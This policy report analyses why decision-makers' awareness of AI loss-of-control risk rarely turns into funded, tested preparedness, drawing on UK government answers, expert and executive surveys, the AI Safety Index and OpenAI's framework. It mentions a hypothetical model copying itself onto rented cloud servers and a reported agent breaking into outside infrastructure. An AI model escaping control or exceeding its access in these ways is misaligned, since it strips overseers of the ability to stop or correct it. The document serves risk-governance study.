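# Why Awareness of AI Risk Among Decision-Makers So Rarely Becomes Preparedness

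## What awareness and preparedness mean, and when a gap between them is a failure

Many officials, executives and AI developers say that artificial intelligence could cause severe harm. Being prepared for that harm also requires somebody with the responsibility, money and legal power to deal with it, and some practice in doing so. Researchers have long studied the gap between awareness and preparedness for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, and in recent years it has become a subject in AI policy too.

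Britain is a clear example. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, raised the prospect of AI systems that evade human control, and said it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". The House of Lords Library quoted the warning in a briefing for peers. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparedness for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The minister for AI replied on 5 March in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), citing research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for research into AI systems that act as people intend. The minister mentioned no plan for a response and no department to lead one.

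The government may have a plan that its four-paragraph answer did not mention, and ministers had taken some steps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written at the government's request, had already proposed a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. In another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the science department's register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios. But these are ways of knowing about a risk, and the same government has gone further on pandemics. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, which brought together ministries, the devolved governments and local responders over three main days. It also describes a review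 of all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, with a team assigned to find weaknesses in the assessment. On AI, the Cabinet Office writes that it continues to explore the challenges.

Awareness is a decision-maker's stated belief that a risk is real and serious. Preparedness is funded, assigned and tested capacity to prevent a harm or respond to it. A written plan alone does not count, because it may have no budget and may never have been tested. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased AI model copying itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud servers. If this happened today, a government that knew who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency order the servers shut down would have at least the beginnings of preparedness, while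 one that first had to call a meeting to decide who was responsible would have only awareness.

This definition is wider than the one in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which covers a government's ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats relating to AI, but not a company's. The gap consists of the risks that decision-makers call serious but are not prepared for. If a minister calls ten risks serious and has funded, tested arrangements for four, the gap is the other six. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners, describes much the same thing as a "gap between judgment and action".

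Three groups of decision-makers could close the gap between awareness and preparedness: governments, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), and the many more organizations that use AI. Each can do things the others cannot. A developer can withhold a model or shut it down. A hospital has no say over how models are trained, but it can keep a way of working without them. Governments can compel the other two groups to act if they have the legal authority. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Gevao, summarizes the Centre's proposals, which include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies and to restrict access to their models.

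### From knowing to being ready

Several steps separate hearing of a risk from being ready for it, and a decision-maker can stop at any of them. The table shows what would happen to 100 hypothetical cases in which someone has noticed a risk, if 70% of the cases that reach each later step get past it.

| Step | What it takes to pass | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the risk | Someone with authority hears of it | 100 |
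| Judging it serious | That person believes it deserves action | 70 |
| Accepting responsibility | A named body agrees that the job is its own | 49 |
| Choosing a measure | The body settles on something specific to do | 34 |
| Funding it | Money and staff arrive | 24 |
| Testing and maintaining it | People rehearse it, repair it and keep it current | 17 |

If 70% of the cases that reach each of the five steps pass it, about 17% pass all five (0.7^5 = 0.168). Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and the 70% is only an illustration. The steps need not be independent, because each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the step before. In this example, 70 of the 100 decision-makers would tell a survey that the risk is serious and 17 would be ready for it, even though the failure rate at any single step would not look scandalous.

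The example also shows how little persuasion can achieve by itself. If a campaign convinced all 100 that the risk was serious and changed nothing else, 24 would end up ready instead of 17. If there were no campaign but the pass rate at each of the four later steps rose from 70% to 90%, 46 would end up ready. In real cases, the steps need not come in order. For example, a law can make a company pay for a safeguard that its managers think is pointless, so the company becomes prepared with hardly any awareness of the risk.

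Preparation for AI risks has stalled at different stages. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress faced urgent warnings about AI slipping out of control but could not agree whether or how to intervene, so the difficulty there was choosing a measure. In Britain, part of the difficulty is responsibility. Mengesha and colleagues report that no body is responsible for working out which capabilities the departments would need between them in an AI crisis. Maintenance can also fail, long after the money has arrived. Mengesha and colleagues also cite a set of American emergency planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of 15 of them about terrorism, which continued to shape the official list of needed capabilities after the threats had changed.

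### Registers, frameworks and if-then commitments

Governments and companies have a few standard tools for moving a risk along this path. The oldest is the risk register, a ranked list of risks, usually scored by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, has 95 entries. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. Likelihood runs from 1 (a chance below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), over the next two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks and over five years for everything else. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They rate the impact of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25%.

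The UK government says that it plans for every risk in its classified assessment through a lead department. Its response to the official Covid-19 inquiry describes central operational plans for each catastrophic risk, which divide the work between that department and the Cabinet Office. But the assessment covers acute risks, meaning sudden events. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure like climate change, and treats it by a different method as one of the 26 entries in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Departments must still show how chronic risks feed into acute ones, as when AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Some general capabilities, such as national stockpiles and expert response teams, would also help in an emergency, whatever its cause.

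Ranking risks by likelihood is difficult for AI because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Even a confident ranking can mislead. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which is how Covid-19 spread. Mengesha and colleagues propose asking which capabilities a government would need across many different scenarios, without first deciding which scenario is likeliest. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. The research team assigned the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, so the figure is only a rough estimate. If it is roughly right, a government with 11 of those 12 capabilities might be little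 better prepared than one with none.

AI developers use a different instrument, called a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. A framework usually centres on an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated threshold is crossed. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without stronger protections if tests show it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Such commitments are attractive because developers only have to recognize when a model has reached the threshold, not forecast when it will.

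AI developers publish different thresholds in their safety frameworks, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The frameworks also deal mostly with prevention. Mengesha (2026) finds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would work together if prevention failed. Mengesha did credit them with firm promises to halt, but that judgement is now partly out of date, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. An if-then commitment is therefore good evidence that a company has chosen a measure, but separate evidence is needed to show whether anyone has funded and tested it.

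### When being unprepared is a mistake

A gap between awareness and preparedness is not always a failure. Nobody can prepare for everything, and there are at least three good reasons not to prepare for a risk that sounds serious.

A decision-maker may call a risk serious and still doubt that it is likely. People often mean only that it would be serious if it happened. Doubts about the likelihood of losing control of AI had some expert support. The House of Lords Library reported in January 2026 that experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk.

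There may also be no measure that works. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A recovery plan is worth having for the former and useless for the latter. But for the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand in ways to restrict what an escaped system could attack, so the impossibility of recovery may not excuse a failure to prepare.

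A gap may also not be a failure if the money does more good elsewhere. A minister who repairs flood defences instead of funding an AI emergency drill leaves a gap, but may save more lives. Whether that is true in a given case depends on a cost-benefit calculation with very uncertain inputs.

Narayan's answer promised to legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". Waiting for better evidence can also be sensible, but only if the missing capacity can be put together quickly once the evidence comes in. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran crisis exercises about an imagined AI emergency. Participants thought that a detailed response plan and rapid means of analysing AI and cyber attacks had to exist before the crisis hit. Mengesha and colleagues likewise judged that a government could not improvise most of the capabilities they rated. Both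 results are opinions about invented events, but they agree, so anyone who prefers to wait bears some burden of proof.

To call a gap a mistake, then, a critic would have to show four things:

1. The decision-maker believed the risk was large enough to act on, or should have believed it on the evidence available at the time.
2. A measure existed that would have reduced the harm, and the decision-maker had the power to take it.
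3. Its expected benefit was greater than its cost, counting what the same money and attention could have achieved elsewhere.
4. Waiting would have thrown away much of that benefit.

A disaster does not by itself show that any of these conditions was met, since a sound decision can turn out badly, and a decade without a disaster does not prove that neglect was wise. For most AI risks, the second and third conditions are the hard ones to establish, because few people have tested the measures and nobody has a settled probability to use in the calculation.

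The third condition also leaves open whose benefit counts. Mengesha argues that a developer gains from speed while society gains from resilience, and that the burden of preparing falls on the few who must slow down or pay for standby capacity. A company can therefore be acting in its own interest when it stays unprepared for a harm that would fall mostly on other people. Rules or payments might change that company's mind. More information will not, although it might persuade a company that had simply misjudged the odds.

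### The kinds of evidence

Surveys are the most direct way to find out what decision-makers believe, but they are a poor measure of what decision-makers can do, because respondents assess themselves. The training company SANS Institute surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners and 57 security leaders in a 2026 study. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, 78% of organizations used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats, up from 45%. The rise in reported shortcomings may mean that defences got worse, or equally that organizations started looking harder for problems. An audit avoids relying on self-assessment by comparing plans, budgets and test records with a standard, but auditors see only what an organization has written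 down and is willing to show. They can therefore miss a secret plan or mistake a well-completed template for capacity.

Neither method explains why a gap exists. Theories of attention and incentives do, but sometimes too easily, since a flexible theory can account for almost any inaction after the fact. Field studies of people who live with real hazards provide a check on these theories. But people who prepare differ from their neighbours in income, experience and much else, so it is hard to tell what made them prepare, and findings about households on a flood plain may not apply to a ministry. Experiments can isolate causes by assigning people at random to different conditions, but they usually involve small stakes and last about an hour, while a government might face the same choice over ten years and three elections.

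Case studies follow a decision through a real organization in more detail than any experiment can. But researchers tend to choose organizations that suffered a disaster, so they rarely learn how many others ignored similar warnings without suffering one. Evaluations test whether a particular programme changed anything, which is what people deciding what to fund most want to know. For rare disasters, evaluators mostly have to count plans written, staff trained or drills held, because the event that would show whether these measures work may not come for decades.

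## What decision-makers say about AI risk and their own readiness

If people lost control of an AI system, a government would turn first to its national security officials. Hardly anyone had surveyed those officials about this possibility until 2026, when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did so for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Many of the officials surveyed expected such a loss of control and doubted that their institutions could respond in time. Surveys of companies have also found plenty of concern about AI, but mostly about other problems, such as wrong answers, cyber attacks and breaches of privacy.

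### National security practitioners

The Institute invited 350 people, found through professional networks and referrals from other participants, and offered each $150 to complete a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI and publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers.

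The respondents' median forecast for the arrival of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Their median estimate of the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or higher. The middle half of these probability estimates ran from 15% to 75% and clustered at both ends, so few respondents held the median view.

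These respondents do not see losing control of AI as a remote risk, unlike the risks in much of the research on why people neglect disasters. If the chance were the same every year, 33% over ten years would be about 4% a year, or 18% over five years, which would put it in the same likelihood band as a pandemic on the British risk register. If American institutions are unprepared for it, the reason can hardly be that the people in this sample thought it too unlikely to prepare for.

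But "outside human control" can mean anything from a test agent that breaks into another company's computers to a permanent takeover, and the respondents thought the worst outcomes much less likely. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

The Institute compared each respondent's estimate of the risk of that catastrophe with the highest risk the same person thought society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. It reports that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. However, only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions, so the 61% represents about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. Respondents chose from ranges, and about 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 22 chose a lower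 one, and 9 chose the same range for both, which leaves open whether they thought the risk exceeded their limit. Of those who answered the question about limits, 24% said they were too uncertain to set one.

The answers about readiness were more pessimistic and less divided. Respondents most often chose speed of response (59%), laws and regulations (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%) as the biggest gaps in American defences against AI threats. They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. In written comments, several said there was no framework for turning a warning sign into a decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents "were clear" on this, but the comments were optional and the report gives no count of those who made the point.

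Forty-two people, most of them cybersecurity experts, rated their confidence that human operators could rein in an AI system that had gone beyond its assigned task in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said it "depends entirely on implementation". That answer is reasonable but not reassuring, because the respondents' own colleagues would be doing the implementing. Almost none of the 42 respondents to the section on nuclear weapons thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

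The respondents thought preparation would help. When they rated ways of reducing catastrophic AI risk on a five-point scale, either 74% or 79% (the report gives both figures) gave model testing one of the top two marks. Large majorities rated emergency preparedness just as favourably, while international coordination came last. They agreed less about whether to slow AI development, with 38% wanting an even balance between speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed.

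So these officials mostly believe that the risk is real and that some measures are worth taking. The Institute did not report whether a respondent's own agency had a plan, a budget or an exercise for losing control of an AI system, so the survey measures awareness much better than preparedness. In their foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive, call the gap between judgment and action the finding "underneath all other findings". Their interpretation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure action.

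### Companies that use AI

A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and Stanford University's AI Index comes closer to measuring both awareness and preparedness. About 500 organizations, none in China, responded between December 2025 and January 2026 through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. For each of 15 risks, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of organizations that considered the risk relevant and the share that were actively mitigating it. The table shows nine of the risks, with results the report labels 2025. Its last column divides the second share by the first, assuming that organizations only mitigate risks they consider relevant.

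| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap in percentage points | Mitigated as a share of relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 81% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 | 78% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | 66% |
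| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 64% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 | 43% |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 | 50% |

For inaccuracy, the gap between recognition and mitigation has nearly closed. In a year, the share of organizations that considered it relevant rose from 60% to 74%, and the share mitigating it rose from 55% to 71%. This suggests that awareness of AI risk sometimes leads to action. Inaccuracy is probably an exception because companies encounter it every day, bear the losses themselves and can reduce it by familiar means, such as having someone check the output.

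The gap between considering a risk relevant and mitigating it is widest, in percentage points, for autonomous or unintended actions, the listed risk closest to loss of control. Out of every 100 organizations, 15 considered this risk relevant but were not mitigating it, while 56 did not consider it relevant to them. If those 15 acted, the number taking some measure would rise from 29 to 44, still a minority. Some of the other 56 may be right, since a company that only uses AI to draft marketing copy has little to fear from autonomous agents. Most businesses would also reasonably regard national security as somebody else's job.

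"Actively mitigated" is also a loose category. An organization could tick it after holding a training session or after testing that staff can shut down an agent mid-task, but only the test would count as preparedness.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores each surveyed organization's practices from 1, where the basics exist, to 4, where a comprehensive programme is fully running. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Organizations that gave clear responsibility to a dedicated AI governance role, or to an internal audit and ethics team, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function.

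A difference of 0.8 is large on a scale that spans only three points, and it fits the idea that preparation stalls when nobody is responsible for it. But only 5% of organizations had no designated owner, so the lower score may be based on about 25 organizations. Governance is also one of the five things McKinsey scores, so naming an owner might raise the total almost by definition. Money could also explain part of the difference, because organizations that spent $25 million or more on responsible AI had higher scores too, and they can easily afford to hire someone to run the programme.

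McKinsey also reports that organizations have become less confident in how they respond to AI incidents. Among those that had experienced an incident, which stayed at about 8%, the share that rated their response good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. But 8% of 500 is only about 40 organizations. The percentages that Stanford HAI published fit 38 organizations in the later year and 64 in the earlier one, so the 42% would be 16 out of 38.

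If both groups were random samples, the true fall could be anywhere from about 6 to 45 percentage points. Something probably got worse, at least in the organizations' own opinion, but they may also have begun to judge themselves more strictly as they learned what a good response involves.

Organizations most often named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle (59%), followed by limited budgets or resources (48%) and regulatory uncertainty (41%). Only 14% named a lack of executive support, which suggests that indifference at the top is not the main problem. Respondents tended to be the people in charge of the work, who may prefer to blame a shortage of money or skills rather than their own bosses. But if their answers are roughly right, convincing executives that AI is risky would not remove the most common obstacles.

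In the autumn of 2025, Beasley, Branson and Pagach of North Carolina State University worked with an accountants' professional body on a larger survey, of 1,735 executives around the world. *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* reports that 46% of organizations regarded AI as a top risk and 30% said that AI risks were a focus of the board or senior management. Between 24 and 27% felt ready, which meant having the talent and computer systems to build AI into the business, or being prepared to comply with new regulations. An organization could meet all three conditions without knowing what to do if an AI system caused serious harm.

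The gap between 46% and 30% is more informative, because both questions were about AI risk. It suggests that many organizations list AI as a serious risk without giving it much of their leaders' time. The 137 respondents from federal and state government showed a similar gap, between 42% and 25%.

Beasley and colleagues also looked separately at the 453 organizations whose business AI had already changed substantially. Of these, 69% called AI a top risk, 65% reported attention from the board or senior management, and about half felt ready. Concern and readiness were both far higher than in the full sample. Heavy AI use may produce both, in which case concern would not be the cause of readiness. Still, these organizations do not seem to worry about AI without acting.

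### Whom the experts hold responsible

Most of these organizations use AI but don't build it, so they could do little about a dangerous model even if they were fully prepared. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts who should deal with which risks. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

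The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic institutions. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the 10 million deaths used in the national security survey. The participants were specialists in AI risk who rated only the areas they knew, and Saeri and colleagues point out that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

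The experts thought that "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures would help a good deal. With such measures, they lowered their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, for example, although five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. A critic would need to show that useful measures exist before calling a lack of preparation a mistake, and these estimates are weak evidence that they do. The researchers did not specify the measures, so each expert could imagine a different package and did not have to say what it would cost.

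The experts agreed more about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. They rated members of the public who are affected by AI, whether or not they use it, only 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability.

The people most able to prevent the harm are therefore mostly not the people who would suffer it. Saeri and colleagues note that the same is true of aircraft and medicines, where safety standards, inspections and lawsuits give manufacturers reasons to protect strangers. For AI, they write, comparable mechanisms are new or missing. Giving primary responsibility to both developers and governments could also let each wait for the other. Developers can say they need rules that bind their competitors, and officials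 can say the companies understand the technology better.

### Whether the awareness is shallow

The gap between concern and preparation may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many decision-makers may not really be worried. A person can agree on a questionnaire that a risk is serious and then not think about it for a year. If so, the failure comes before money or organization can become an obstacle.

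EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) gives this explanation some support. In March and April 2025, EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It compared their answers with those of consumers in a separate study. Consumers were far more likely than executives to worry that organizations would fail to hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI (58% against 23%) or would not comply with AI policies and regulations (52% against 23%). Of the executives' companies, 76% were using AI agents or planned to within a year, but only 56% were familiar with the risks.

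The comparison is weakened by the fact that executives were judging organizations like their own. They may have been complacent, or they may have known about safeguards that consumers could not see. Averaged over EY's list of concerns, 38% of chief executives expressed concern, compared with 23 to 28% of people in other senior roles and 53% of consumers, so the executives with the most authority were more worried than their colleagues. The questions dealt with ordinary corporate conduct, though, and someone relaxed about compliance could still fear a catastrophe.

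Legislators' public statements show what they say about AI without a questionnaire to prompt them. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong forum post, used one AI model to search for public statements about AI by every current member of Congress and another to score them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across all domains. Roughly 20 of the 535 voting members had made statements suggesting they took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.

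Taking AGI seriously did not always mean worrying about losing control of it. The author listed 21 members and described about a third of them as concerned only or mainly with losing a race to China. For those members, believing that powerful AI is coming would be a reason to build it faster.

The author says the scores are noisy, and the AI models used suggest that the work predates the AI incidents of summer 2026. A commenter who works in policy added that politicians' public statements differ from their beliefs, and that a member can express concern about a problem and vote against every bill that addresses it. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a worried member may think the subject won't win votes. Still, the count is so low that shallow awareness probably explains much of Congress's lack of preparedness, at least up to the time of the analysis.

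Lack of awareness is a poor explanation for unpreparedness among the national security practitioners, 85% of whom work on AI risks and opportunities. It may explain much of the unpreparedness in companies, where most respondents did not consider autonomous actions relevant. Decision-makers who have not noticed the risk would need different help from those who have noticed but cannot act, and a single average for "awareness" does not show how many are in each group.

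### What the surveys cannot show

People who care about AI risk are more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix on limitations that their sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. At the extreme, if all 239 invited people who did not complete the survey would have put the chance of losing control below 10%, the share at 10% or higher would fall from 87% of respondents to about 28% of those invited. The true share is probably much closer to 87%, but the invitations went out through the Institute's own contacts, and no calculation can correct for that. All the respondents were also based in the United States.

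*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that its survey closed just before OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into outside infrastructure. The same questions might have produced higher numbers a month later, and perhaps lower ones a year after that.

Sponsors can influence a survey through the choice of questions and of which results to publicize, even without changing the answers. The Institute says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that the Future of Life Institute changed any data. But a Future of Life Institute employee offered policy recommendations at the launch, where the survey's lead author also described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That description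 overstates a median of 33%. McKinsey and EY have a commercial interest because they sell advice to companies with gaps in their AI governance. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the data or the analysis. The studies are also not fully independent of one another, because the national security survey's lead author co-authored the Delphi study.

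Self-assessment is probably the most serious problem for measuring preparedness. EY found that 18% of chief executives said their organization had strong controls for fairness and bias in AI, compared with an average of 33% across all the senior executives surveyed. A figure for "companies with strong controls" therefore depends partly on the roles of the people who answered. Neither group had to provide evidence of a control.

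None of these studies links one person's belief to what that person's organization later did. The McKinsey survey has two years of results, but they are averages for the whole sample, so they don't show whether an organization that recognized a risk in the first year still did in the second. To find out whether awareness leads to preparedness, researchers would have to record what particular decision-makers believe, then check their organizations' budgets and test records a year or two later.

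## What audits of plans, budgets and promises show

Outsiders can assess how ready an organization is by reading its policies, test reports and accounts instead of sending it a questionnaire. Several groups have done this for AI developers and the British government. They found many written policies, fewer firm commitments, and little that outsiders could confirm had been tested.

### The AI Safety Index

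The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the widest of these audits, and its July edition covers nine developers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. They chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and the results for two domains. It also shows which companies completed the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

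| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Completed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
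| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Every company got its lowest score, or tied for its lowest, in existential safety, which includes its plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. Six of the nine failed in this category. The reviewers gave some credit for Meta's provisions on loss of control and Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models, but they judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They were also unimpressed by research on reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". That is a little harsh, since a company can't stop a misbehaving system it hasn't noticed. But detection only helps if somebody has the authority to act on it. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure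 linking a breached danger threshold to a decision about release.

The letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ represents. Of the eight companies the institute also graded in the winter, four fell, one rose and three stayed the same.

The four companies that did not complete the questionnaire ranked lowest. They may have the weakest safeguards, or they may have told the reviewers the least. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a secretive company with excellent safeguards would still get poor marks. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they could do in an emergency.

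The institute is also an advocate. It says it wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when announcing them that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concern about advanced AI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the seven reviewers agreed or how much the harshest lowered the average. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, but it would have seen many of the same facts, including that four of the nine companies had not published a full safety framework.

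Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes developers of open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and run themselves. Customers can add safety controls that suit their work, and outsiders can examine the model. Mistral also said it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. The complaint about the method is fair, since its indicators were designed for companies that run their own models. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it has to do more of its preparation before release, and a published framework would show whether it had.

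### Weakened promises to pause

The reviewers' most serious charge is that the companies with the best grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. The Future of Life Institute reports that some of the four now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

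The companies argue that a developer that stops alone loses money and influence, and that the danger may be no smaller if its competitors carry on. Mengesha and colleagues accept the first point, writing that a firm with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of stopping alone. However, if all four companies waited for proof that the others had stopped, none would go first. The pledge would take effect only once somebody had built a way to verify a pause, a form of preparedness the companies lack.

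Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further than the published findings when he said the companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". A conditional pledge leaves a company free to release a dangerous model, but it does not mean the company plans to release one.

### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

The wording of a safety framework matters most when a company is under pressure to ignore it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) assesses how strongly each clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy binds the company. It uses a scale from design theory, on which a document can demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action.

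Coggins and colleagues first compared OpenAI's policy with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk. OpenAI asked its staff for some evaluation of three of them (biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself). For another three, including AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of people, it asked only for research. It allowed evaluation of the other 18 but did not ask for it. Those 18 include discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on severe harm can reasonably leave to other documents. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Coggins and colleagues also note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for deception, bias and other problems that the policy did not prioritize.

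Their findings about authority are more worrying. Under the policy, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates:

- appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards;
- decides how much money and staff the work receives;
- can reject the group's recommendations, or decide without consulting it.

The board's safety committee can review these decisions and the board can reverse them, but they don't require the board's approval beforehand. The policy names people to do the work, which is one part of preparedness, but leaves the funding to the chief executive, who has the strongest commercial reasons to keep it low.

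OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model. To do so, it would have to confirm the rival's release, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI itself would interpret them, probably in a hurry.

Coggins and colleagues conclude that the policy guarantees no protective measures. Their method makes that conclusion almost inevitable, because they reason that the policy is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and no voluntary policy could pass that test. But the chief executive can overrule the safety group whether or not one accepts this reasoning, and that power seems to have lasted. In July 2026, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index were still recommending that OpenAI remove its leaders'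 ability to override the group.

### How AI falls outside the British risk assessment

The British government plans for every risk in its classified National Security Risk Assessment, so the rules for including a risk partly determine what the country prepares for.

The older rules required a credible possibility that the event would happen within two years, according to an official description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In general, this meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody intended to carry it out and was able to, and that the country was vulnerable. According to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a member of the House of Lords committee that examined the system told the House that the system was biased against unlikely but very damaging risks and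 "completely deficient" at planning for long-term ones.

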